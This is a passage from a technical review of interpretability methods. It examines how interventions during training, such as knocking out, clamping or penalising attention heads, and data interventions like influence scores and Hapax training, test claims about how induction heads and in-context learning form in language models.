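| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | heads only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | heads for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
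| 7B | heads only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | heads for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

According to the paper, removing the emergent heads "consistently degrades performance". This is true of the smaller model, although its drop on AIME from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem out of the 30 in a year's exam. In the larger model, three of the four scores went up. The damage in the smaller model is also not specific to the emergent heads. Removing heads from the base circuit did more harm on GPQA and AMC, and removing the trivia heads destroyed performance.

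The SFT knockouts had much larger effects. Removing about ten emergent heads cut scores sharply, often to near zero. This shows that the fine-tuned model depends on those heads, but not whether the base model did too. Running the same knockout on the base model would show whether it did.

Another of the researchers' experiments comes close to this for GRPO. They took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of training on school-level word problems and halved their output in the base model. The base model's score fell from 13.3 to 3.3 on AIME 2024 but rose from 56 to 63 on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. The AIME drop is only three problems, but if the effects are real, these heads already influenced the base model's answers before GRPO began. Training may have changed their role without creating it, which would be closer to what Prakash and colleagues found.

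### From a changed part to a training method

Paired experiments can test whether a component changed by fine-tuning accounts for a difference in behaviour between two particular models. The claim that "DPO works by dampening toxic neurons" is broader, because it describes what DPO tends to do. Results from one base model and one DPO model can't support it, however good the patching, because training with another seed or another set of preference pairs might lower toxicity through a different mechanism.

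To test the broader claim, a researcher would need to train several models with each method on the same data, then repeat this with other data. If the toxic neurons weakened in every DPO run but not when another method lowered toxicity by the same amount, the change would be specific to DPO. If they weakened whenever toxicity fell, the change would have more to do with the goal of lowering toxicity than with the method used.

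Existing studies have made some of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues found their four groups in DPO versions of four base models, so the pattern isn't peculiar to GPT-2, but they didn't compare DPO with other methods. Goat and FLoat were trained on the same data, one with LoRA and one without. Their circuits are similar, which suggests that LoRA wasn't responsible for the result. Vicuna was trained on different data and hardly improved at tracking boxes, but its developers also trained it separately, so the data isn't the only difference.

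*Thinking Sparks!* also used one mathematics dataset to compare SFT with GRPO, but its main Qwen experiments set the learning rate 40 times higher for SFT. Larger updates might add more lasting heads under either method. When the researchers repeated the comparison on a small Llama model, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern they describe as closer to SFT. They suggest that Llama's weaker mathematical ability explains this, but call the evidence correlational. Training each method at several matched learning rates, with several seeds, would show how much of the contrast comes from the method. This should be feasible, since the researchers did all the training and testing on two GPUs.

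## Interventions on heads during training

To find out whether a model needed a head to learn an ability, a researcher has to change the head during training and see what the model learns. Knocking out the head in a finished model or at a checkpoint can't show this.

Suppose the researcher sets the output of head $h$ to zero at every training step and leaves it there. The training program now computes every gradient with the head missing, so each update fits the remaining components to working without it. If $\theta$ stands for the ordinary weights and $\theta_{-h}$ for those from this altered run, the two experiments measure different losses in performance:

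$$\underbrace{M(\theta)-M(\theta;\,O_h\leftarrow 0)}_{\text{removed afterwards}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{M(\theta)-M(\theta_{-h};\,O_h\leftarrow 0)}_{\text{removed throughout}}$$

If removing a head from the finished model lowers accuracy from 99% to 60%, but a model trained without that head also reaches 99%, then the finished model depends on the head even though the head wasn't necessary for learning the task.

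Disabling a head is the simplest intervention. Clamping, which sets activations to prescribed values, is more general because it can supply a working component from the first training step as well as remove one. A penalty adds a loss term that increases with a particular kind of attention, which discourages heads of that kind from forming but doesn't rule them out.

### Learning a task with one head

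Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on a task solvable only from the prompt. Each prompt shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. The labels are random in every prompt, so memorising which character goes with which label doesn't help. An induction circuit solves the task by finding the earlier match and copying the label after it. The main model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and was trained on 50 characters and five labels.

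The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gives 50% accuracy, and then plateaued. Later, the loss fell suddenly, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads appeared in the second layer.

In the finished model, removing the strongest of these heads, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. But the model was still 98% accurate with Head 3 and none of the other seven, and about as accurate with the other seven and no Head 3. Because the heads were redundant, removing them one at a time made each look unimportant.

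To find out whether the model needed several heads to learn, Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. All eight models learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model. So no particular head is necessary for learning this task, not even Head 3, but the extra heads speed up learning. Knocking out heads in the finished model couldn't have revealed this effect on speed.

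Head 3 also learned fastest on its own, which may be why it became the strongest. Across five seeds, heads that learned faster on their own tended to be stronger in the full model. But learning speed doesn't fully explain the order in which heads appear, since Head 1 was the second to appear in the full model and the third slowest on its own. Training Head 3 with any one other head lowered the loss almost as early as training all eight, so adding a second head provided most of the gain in speed.

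### Why the loss waits and then drops

A plateau followed by a sudden drop can occur when several parts are useful only in combination. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy loss,

$$\mathcal L(a,b,c)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\big)^2,$$

where training adjusts the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the starred vectors are fixed targets. Each vector stands for one part of a circuit.

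In the simplest case, each vector is a single number and the target is 1. The gradient for $a$ has size $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, each has a gradient of about 0.01, so they hardly move. Holding $c$ at 1 raises the gradient for $a$ to about 0.1, and holding both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. In the last case, $a$ approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau.

When all three vectors are zero, every gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others (a saddle point). A small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$. With two vectors, the decrease would be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is larger for small steps, so a third vector makes the plateau longer.

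The toy model suggests a test. Supply some parts of the circuit ready-made and train the rest. If the loss still has a plateau and a sudden drop, at least two interacting parts probably remain to be learned. Singh and colleagues ran this test on the induction circuit, using Head 3 as the only second-layer head:

| Supplied from the start | Loss curve while the rest is learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
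| Attention to the previous token, in one first-layer head | much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| The first-layer step and copying | close to a smooth exponential |
| The whole matching operation, including the first-layer step | smooth exponential |

Singh et al. (2024) conclude that the sudden drop in loss comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token step in the first layer, the induction head's matching of query and key, and its copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had suspected the first two but often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

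The evidence that matching and copying are separate subcircuits is good, because the model learned each one smoothly when the experimenters supplied everything else. The evidence that the first-layer step is a single subcircuit is weaker, because none of these runs left it as the only thing to learn.

### Clamping compared with checkpoints

A researcher could instead take each checkpoint of an ordinary run, make its matching perfect, and measure the remaining loss to see how well that checkpoint copies. When Singh and colleagues did this, copying appeared to improve suddenly, although it improved smoothly when matching was perfect throughout training.

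The toy model explains the difference. In an ordinary run, copying receives only a weak gradient until matching starts to work, so it plateaus with the rest of the circuit. The checkpoint measurements correctly show when copying improved, but they don't show that the other subcircuits were delaying its improvement.

Clamping also helps explain why adding characters or labels to the task delayed the sudden drop in loss. With the other subcircuits clamped, more characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse. This makes sense because telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and telling more labels apart requires more precise copying. When the researchers clamped only the first-layer step, both changes slowed learning, and the different causes weren't visible in the loss curves. The result for labels is a little less reliable because, with some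 seeds, an ordinary model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

### How a ready-made part changes the problem

Singh and colleagues gave a model a ready-made first layer by copying the weights from a finished model. The second layer learned much faster when the two models had started from the same initial weights than when they had started from different seeds. Models trained from different seeds carry the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn to read the right ones. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore clamped activations instead of copying weights. To supply matching, for example, they fixed Head 3's attention entirely on the correct label.

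Clamping activations can make the remaining task easier than usual. The first-layer clamp gives the second layer separate inputs for matching and copying, whereas an ordinary residual stream adds the two together. The copying clamp sets the logits of all labels outside the prompt to −1 billion, so the model never has to learn to ignore them. The clamped runs show which parts delay one another, but they don't show how long each part would take to form in an ordinary model.

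Learning can also slow when heads are fixed to a correct attention pattern. Fixing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely. The researchers suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying, which they could not do once fixed.

Clamping a head may also cause the rest of the model to learn a different algorithm. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, while leaving the other heads active. The model still learned smoothly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Good performance under a clamp therefore doesn't show that the model learned its usual circuit.

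### An ability that appears and then fades

The same group later used clamping to study why in-context learning sometimes disappears with further training (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The model again labelled handwritten characters, but each of 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training. The prompt always included another image from the class in question, so the model could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

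The model first learned to copy the label that followed the matching image. Later it switched to a hybrid strategy, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning. It recalled the character's label from training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The researchers could tell which strategy dominated by swapping the two labels in the prompt, because copying and recall then give opposite answers.

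To locate the change, they put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints. This made little difference to behaviour in checkpoints where the induction heads had already formed. The second-layer heads therefore took part in both strategies, and the switch came from the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

One experiment tested whether the slow development of recall helped in-context learning to form. It used prompts with random labels, where only in-context learning works. A model trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. A new model learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were fixed at their final values from the earlier run. But that earlier run had included in-context learning, which might have shaped those weights.

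They therefore repeated the test with weights from a model trained only on constrained recall. Weights saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones didn't. The researchers suggest that the later weights had become too specialised. This is good evidence that learning one strategy can prepare parts of a model for another, but only for a limited time. The failures are harder to interpret because this experiment fixed weights, and the 2024 experiments had shown that this method is sensitive to how well the layers fit together.

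Recall can also prevent in-context learning. When the researchers continued training on the original data from later checkpoints of the recall-only run, in-context learning never appeared. When they started from early checkpoints, it appeared and then faded.

Singh and colleagues extend the toy loss to represent both effects:

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

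Here $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. In-context learning uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while recall uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, and the last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$. Recall is the better solution in the long run because of $\mu$, but $d$ is a longer vector and takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ therefore grows first and later returns to zero.

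If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning should persist. The researchers tried to bring $\mu$ to zero by making the relevant image in the prompt identical to the one the model had to label, which made matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, as the toy model had predicted, although the toy model leaves out most of what happens inside a transformer.

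### Penalising attention to grammatical neighbours

Clamping requires the experimenter to know what the right activations would be. This is difficult in natural text, so Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a penalty instead in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object.

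This kind of attention appeared abruptly during ordinary training, and performance on a grammar test called BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and the model passes if it finds the acceptable one more probable. To test whether the attention contributed to the jump, the researchers changed the loss to

$$L(x)=L_{\text{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

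Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$. The score $\gamma$ for two words is the sum of the largest attention weight any head places from the first to the second and the largest any head places from the second to the first. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it.

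The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

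The lasting penalty prevented the jump in grammatical ability and made the model worse at predicting words. The model trained with the reward had an even higher loss but still scored 0.74 on BLiMP. This suggests that the penalized model's lower BLiMP score reflects an effect more specific to grammar than general damage.

The penalised model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. This supports a weaker claim than the one made by Chen and colleagues, who describe the attention structure as necessary for handling complex grammar. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

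Comparing ordinary models would have suggested that the structure didn't matter, because across 25 BERT models with different seeds, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were no better at BLiMP or at predicting hidden words. This result is compatible with the penalty's effect if a model needs some minimum amount of the structure and gains little from more. The reward experiment fits that explanation, because BLiMP scores jumped before the attention structure had finished growing.

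The timing of the penalty also matters. Applying it for only 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more strongly afterwards, and slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the usual abrupt rise in grammatical attention did not occur, even after the penalty ended. Around step 6,000, the penalized model had begun to learn another strategy, which appears to rely more on distant context. Removing the penalty during that transition produced the worst models.

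Chen and colleagues also point out that knockouts in a finished model can exaggerate a part's importance. A part may develop early and later lose its function, yet be so entangled with other parts that removing it still does damage. They cite earlier work in which a network needed neurons that respond selectively to one class of input only early in training.

The effect of the penalty is also hard to isolate, because words that depend on each other are often close together. The penalised model's attention became less concentrated on nearby words, so its lower BLiMP score could come partly from losing local attention in general. Penalising attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help separate this effect from that of losing attention between grammatically related words. Chen and colleagues accept that some closely related structure may be responsible, but they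 note that when they shifted the timing of the attention structure, grammatical ability still appeared after it.

### Removing specialised heads or preventing them

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, compared removing heads after they form with preventing them from forming. They wanted to explain why language models at first get better at predicting human reading times during training and then often get worse, even as they keep improving at predicting text. People tend to read a word more slowly when it's less predictable, so researchers measure how much a model's word probabilities improve a statistical prediction of reading times.

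In most of their data, the decline began at about the time induction heads and grammatical attention appeared. This held even when changes in batch size made the heads appear earlier or later. The researchers considered two explanations. The heads might directly make the model's predictions less humanlike, in which case removing them should improve the fit. Alternatively, their appearance might change what the model learns next, in which case removing them afterwards would not undo that change.

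To test the first explanation, they removed heads one at a time from two small GPT-2-type models and three Pythia models, at five checkpoints each. They checked whether removing more specialised heads improved the fit to four sets of reading times more. The results were inconsistent. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, heads with higher induction scores tended to harm the fit to one set of reading times ($r=0.7$). But in the GPT-2-type models the relationship with induction scores generally went the other way, and more than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation.

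Aoyama and Wilcox also report that no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is hard to reconcile with their example of a 0.7 correlation across Pythia-70M's 48 heads, which has a standard $p$-value far below one in a million. The corrected threshold for 200 tests would be 0.00025. Heads in one model aren't fully independent, so the standard calculation is only a guide. The main evidence against the first explanation is still the disagreement between models and reading-time datasets.

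To test the second explanation, they trained two-layer GPT-2-type models with penalties on grammatical attention or on the copying attention of induction heads. The grammatical penalty generally gave a better fit at the end of training (10 billion tokens). For one dataset, the fit levelled off or kept improving after the point where it had declined in the ordinary model. The copying penalty had mixed effects, and on the MECO dataset it made the fit worse at both penalty strengths. In many penalised models, the fit still declined somewhat.

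Removing specialised heads had no consistent benefit, but preventing grammatical attention from developing partly preserved the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the appearance of these heads changes later learning. This is plausible, because removing a head leaves in place everything the other weights learned while it was active.

But the experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. The knockouts removed one head at a time, so redundant heads could have hidden an effect, while the penalties acted on every head at once. The knockouts in the GPT-2-type models also used checkpoints from the first 256 million tokens, but the benefit of the penalties was clearest much later, at the end of training. Removing all the specialised heads together from the final two-layer model would be a fairer comparison.

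The penalties may also have helped simply by making the models worse at predicting text. After the peak, models that predict text better fit reading times worse, so almost any lasting damage to prediction might preserve some of the fit. The grammatical penalty lowered BLiMP scores, and the copying penalty lowered in-context learning. At about 64 million tokens, when induction heads would have formed, the copying penalty temporarily made later words harder to predict than earlier ones. Comparing penalised and ordinary models with the same loss would show whether the penalties did more than slow the model's progress. Removing the penalty late in training would test whether the fit declines once the heads form.

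### From small models to large ones

Most of these training experiments used two-layer models. BERT has 12 layers, but it learns from text on both sides of a hidden word, unlike the models used in most studies of induction. Singh and colleagues' standard runs took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, but training a large language model many times with different interventions would be expensive. They estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as measuring checkpoints, though clamped models may need far fewer iterations.

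Finding a suitable target may be harder than doing the computation. In the character task, every prompt has the same layout, so the experimenters know exactly where a perfect induction head should attend. In ordinary text, several earlier words may be relevant, and it isn't clear which of them a head should attend to. Because of this problem, Aoyama and Wilcox calculated their copying penalty on repeated sequences of random tokens. Such a penalty can suppress copying on those sequences, but this doesn't show how much copying it prevents in natural text.

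## Changing the training data and retraining

Penalising the attention pattern that induction heads use can fail to stop a model from copying in natural text. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first applied such a penalty on repeated random sequences, but the model kept the attention pattern, and kept copying, in natural text. When they applied the penalty to the training text itself, the pattern weakened, but the model still learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting every head whose induction score passed 0.3, but their 160-million-parameter model then developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

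Copying still lowered the loss on the training text, so training kept producing heads that copied. Şahin and colleagues therefore changed what the model learned from the text instead.

In a data intervention, the researcher removes, repeats or alters training examples and retrains the model. A claim about the data requires this second set of weights, which a knockout can't provide.

### Estimating the influence of one example

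The simplest data intervention is to leave out one example, retrain the model and check whether the head changed. Doing this for every example is impractical. Pythia-14M was trained on about a million sequences during the 1,000 steps in which its induction heads formed, so testing them all would take about a million training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They give the rate at which some quantity $f$ would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R$. Adding $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the loss moves the minimum to $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, where the gradient is again zero:

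$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the first term is about $H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The weights therefore move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$\mathcal I(z,f)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

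A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would raise $f$.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the loss $(\theta-z)^2/2$, and three training examples, 1, 2 and 6. The loss is lowest at their mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The influence of the third example on $\theta$ is $-(3-6)=3$. Removing that example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/3$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall to 2. Retraining without it gives 1.5. The formula is a linear estimate, so it becomes less accurate as the change to the data grows.

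In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues choose an $f$ that describes one head. For an induction head, they use repeated random sequences, and $f$ is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the head's average attention to the preceding token. They calculate the gradients and the Hessian only for the head's own weights.

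Even then the Hessian is large. One head's query matrix in Pythia-160M has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights, so its Hessian has about 2.4 billion entries. Chen and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which starts from

$$H\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[xx^\top],\quad S=\mathbb E[gg^\top],$$

where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. Inverting $A$ and $S$ separately is much cheaper than inverting $H$. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation's eigenvalues using the gradients of individual examples. Scoring the training data for one head took 11.6 hours on an A100 GPU for Pythia-14M, 47.3 hours for Pythia-160M and 384 hours for OLMo-2-7B.

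Another reason to distrust the scores is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum, but Chen and colleagues apply it while the heads are still forming. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes classical influence functions as static for this reason. Its Bayesian alternative measures the change in the average of $f$ over a distribution of weights, which is well defined at any point in training.

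The scores also leave out indirect effects. A training example that strengthens a previous-token head may help an induction head in a later layer, but a calculation over the induction head's own weights would miss this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that adding up effects along every path would introduce too much noise. Influence scores are therefore best used for choosing which examples to test, and the evidence should come from retraining.

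### Removing and repeating influential examples

Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the original settings, data order and random seeds. In each model, they chose one induction head and one previous-token head, and for each head they scored every training sequence from the period when it formed. For the induction head in Pythia-14M, they selected the 100,000 highest-scoring sequences out of 1,024,000.

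One set of runs blocked the gradients from the selected sequences, so the model learned nothing from them. Another set inserted extra copies of those sequences shortly before the head's usual rise. Control runs removed or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

Blocking the selected sequences delayed or weakened the development of both kinds of head, and repeating them sped it up. The random changes had little effect. In a stricter control for the induction head, the inserted sequences contained the same repeated two- and three-token strings as the selected ones and were matched to them on other properties, such as source. The selected sequences still had the largest effect, so the influence scores capture more than the presence of repeated strings.

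An ablation test also supports these results. Chen and colleagues zeroed the chosen head in Pythia-14M on sequences in which a random three-token pattern recurs, and measured how far the logit of the pattern's last token fell. The training runs ranked in the same order by this drop as by attention score.

The selected sequences affected how fast the induction heads developed, but the remaining text was enough to produce them. The altered models eventually reached induction scores similar to the ordinary model's, so Chen and colleagues' claim that the selected sequences are necessary for the circuit to develop is too strong. Even when the researchers blocked the gradients from a random 95% of sequences, the induction score rose appreciably.

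In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet did prevent induction, using a different intervention. They measured how the internal structure of a 3-million-parameter language model responds to reweighting its training data, and used this to find the patterns in the data most closely tied to the induction circuit. They then changed the weight of those patterns from the start of training. Giving them more weight produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing them stopped the circuit from forming. By contrast, Chen and colleagues removed at most about a tenth of the sequences over a limited period, which left plenty of other text to learn induction from.

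Measuring a single head can also mislead in larger models. In Pythia-160M, the data interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who measured only that head might conclude that the model had lost induction, even though other heads had taken over.

### Text that encourages induction

The sequences with the most influence on induction heads were very repetitive. They included LaTeX, XML, program code, database records and apparent junk, such as the string "Aczg" repeated many times. This makes sense, because a head that copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared greatly reduces the loss on such text.

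The influential sequences weren't concentrated around the sudden rise in induction. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later in training, the replacements still worked better than random text. The rise therefore doesn't require an unusual batch of data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain amount of practice and that repetitive text supplies more of it per sequence.

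Researchers had linked statistical properties of data to in-context learning before they could trace individual heads to their training text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. In-context learning emerged when items came in bursts and there were many rare classes, and it was stronger when an item's meaning could change. Models that learned to use the context usually relied less on information stored in their weights, but a model could do both if the classes followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop in-context learning.

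Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for similar rules in language models. They found that the number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads start to form is approximately

$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size means that induction starts after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

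For Pythia's batches, the rule predicts that the rise starts at about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Chen and colleagues saw the main rise in Pythia-14M between steps 1,200 and 2,000. Part of the gap exists because the rule predicts when the rise starts, not when most of it happens. But Pythia-14M is also smaller than the models the rule covers, and size may matter more for models that small.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the proportion of text passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping $B$ and $C$ fixed. More repetition made induction heads develop faster and become stronger, but didn't significantly change when they started to form ($p=0.12$). With only a few runs, the experiment could have missed a small change. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

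They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is how often an earlier token reappears. Reliability is how often a reappearing token is followed by the same token as before. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" adds to frequency, and a second "sat" after it would add to reliability.

They trained 60 two-layer models on text generated from the token-pair statistics of ordinary English, with different combinations of the two. If 10% of tokens were returning ones and the earlier continuation followed 90% of the time, induction heads formed. If 90% were returning ones and the earlier continuation followed 10% of the time, they didn't. Repeated pairs are equally common in both cases, since 0.1 × 0.9 is the same either way, so reliability matters more than frequency. The fitted boundary between success and failure was

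$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Induction heads can also form without natural language. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences of meaningless tokens and found that, by the attention score, induction heads formed only if each token depended on the one before it and repetition was frequent and reliable enough. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only in data that also had a Zipfian distribution and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

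### Training without a reward for copying

Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning changed along with the induction heads. They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. Removing the influential sequences made this score worse, and repeating them improved it. They present this as direct causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning, but acknowledge that an unmeasured common cause is possible.

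Şahin and colleagues settled on a data intervention that works in the opposite direction, which they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. If a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the same sequence, Hapax leaves the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. The token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it at that position. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", for example, the second "sat" would be left out of the loss.

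Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models, one ordinary and one Hapax, for 20,000 steps using Pythia's settings. Hapax excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on induction-style attention, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's top ten heads by this score lowered the logit of the token they attended to instead of raising it.

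The Hapax model did worse when the answer had to be copied from the question. For instance, its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The Hapax model was significantly worse on 23 of 28 such tasks and better on one.

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model must produce something that isn't in the question, such as a country's capital. Each prompt gave five solved examples. For the last two columns of the table, the researchers also kept the correct answer out of those examples. All figures are average accuracies in percent.

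| Task type | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer not in examples | Hapax, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

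The averages in the first two columns are close, but the Hapax model was far worse at classification. Şahin and colleagues attribute some of the ordinary model's success to repeating labels from the examples, and the last two columns support this. The ordinary model's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the correct label was kept out of the examples.

But this version of the test probably favours Hapax. Hapax training discourages repetition, which helps when none of the words the model has already seen can be the right answer. On the sentiment task, the Hapax model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The first two columns likely favour the ordinary model, and the last two likely favour the Hapax model. The change made almost no difference on word forms and translation, so those are the fairest comparisons, and the Hapax model did better on both.

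This is good evidence that a model can learn some abstractive tasks from examples without the usual surge of induction heads. It comes mainly from one pair of billion-parameter models with low accuracy on many tasks, though Şahin and colleagues report similar trends with other seeds. The experiment weakened induction but did not eliminate it. A stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens, lowered accuracy on repeated random sequences by 89%. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, but this version excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss, so the drop could be due to less copying or less training.

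### Several paths from data to ability

The two studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues' score improves with any drop in loss later in a text, and much of that drop comes from copying. By a similar measure, the Hapax model was worse at predicting the 500th token than the 50th. When Şahin and colleagues used only positions where neither token completed a repeated pair, the Hapax model scored slightly better than the ordinary model. Data that strengthens copying will therefore improve a loss-based score, whether or not it helps with tasks such as naming capitals.

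The other difficulty is that changing the data can affect many parts of a model at once. Let $h$ be the state of the induction heads, $r$ the state of everything else in the model, and $A(h,r)$ the resulting ability. A data intervention turns $h$ into $h'$ and $r$ into $r'$, so retraining measures

$$A(h',r')-A(h,r).$$

Let $A(h,r)$ be the model's ability, where $h$ measures the induction heads and $r$ measures the rest of the model. The effect of changing only the heads is $A(h',r)-A(h,r)$, with $r$ held fixed. Suppose repeating some LaTeX in the training data raises $h$, $r$ and the ability each from 0.4 to 0.5. The ability might equal $h$, $r$ or their average, so the joint rise doesn't show that the ability depends on the heads.

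Repetitive text could plausibly act through $r$. For example, it trains previous-token heads more, and components other than induction heads may also use the output of those heads. Chen and colleagues' comparison is therefore strong evidence that the selected text affects both induction heads and measured in-context learning, but weaker evidence that the change in induction heads causes the change in in-context learning.

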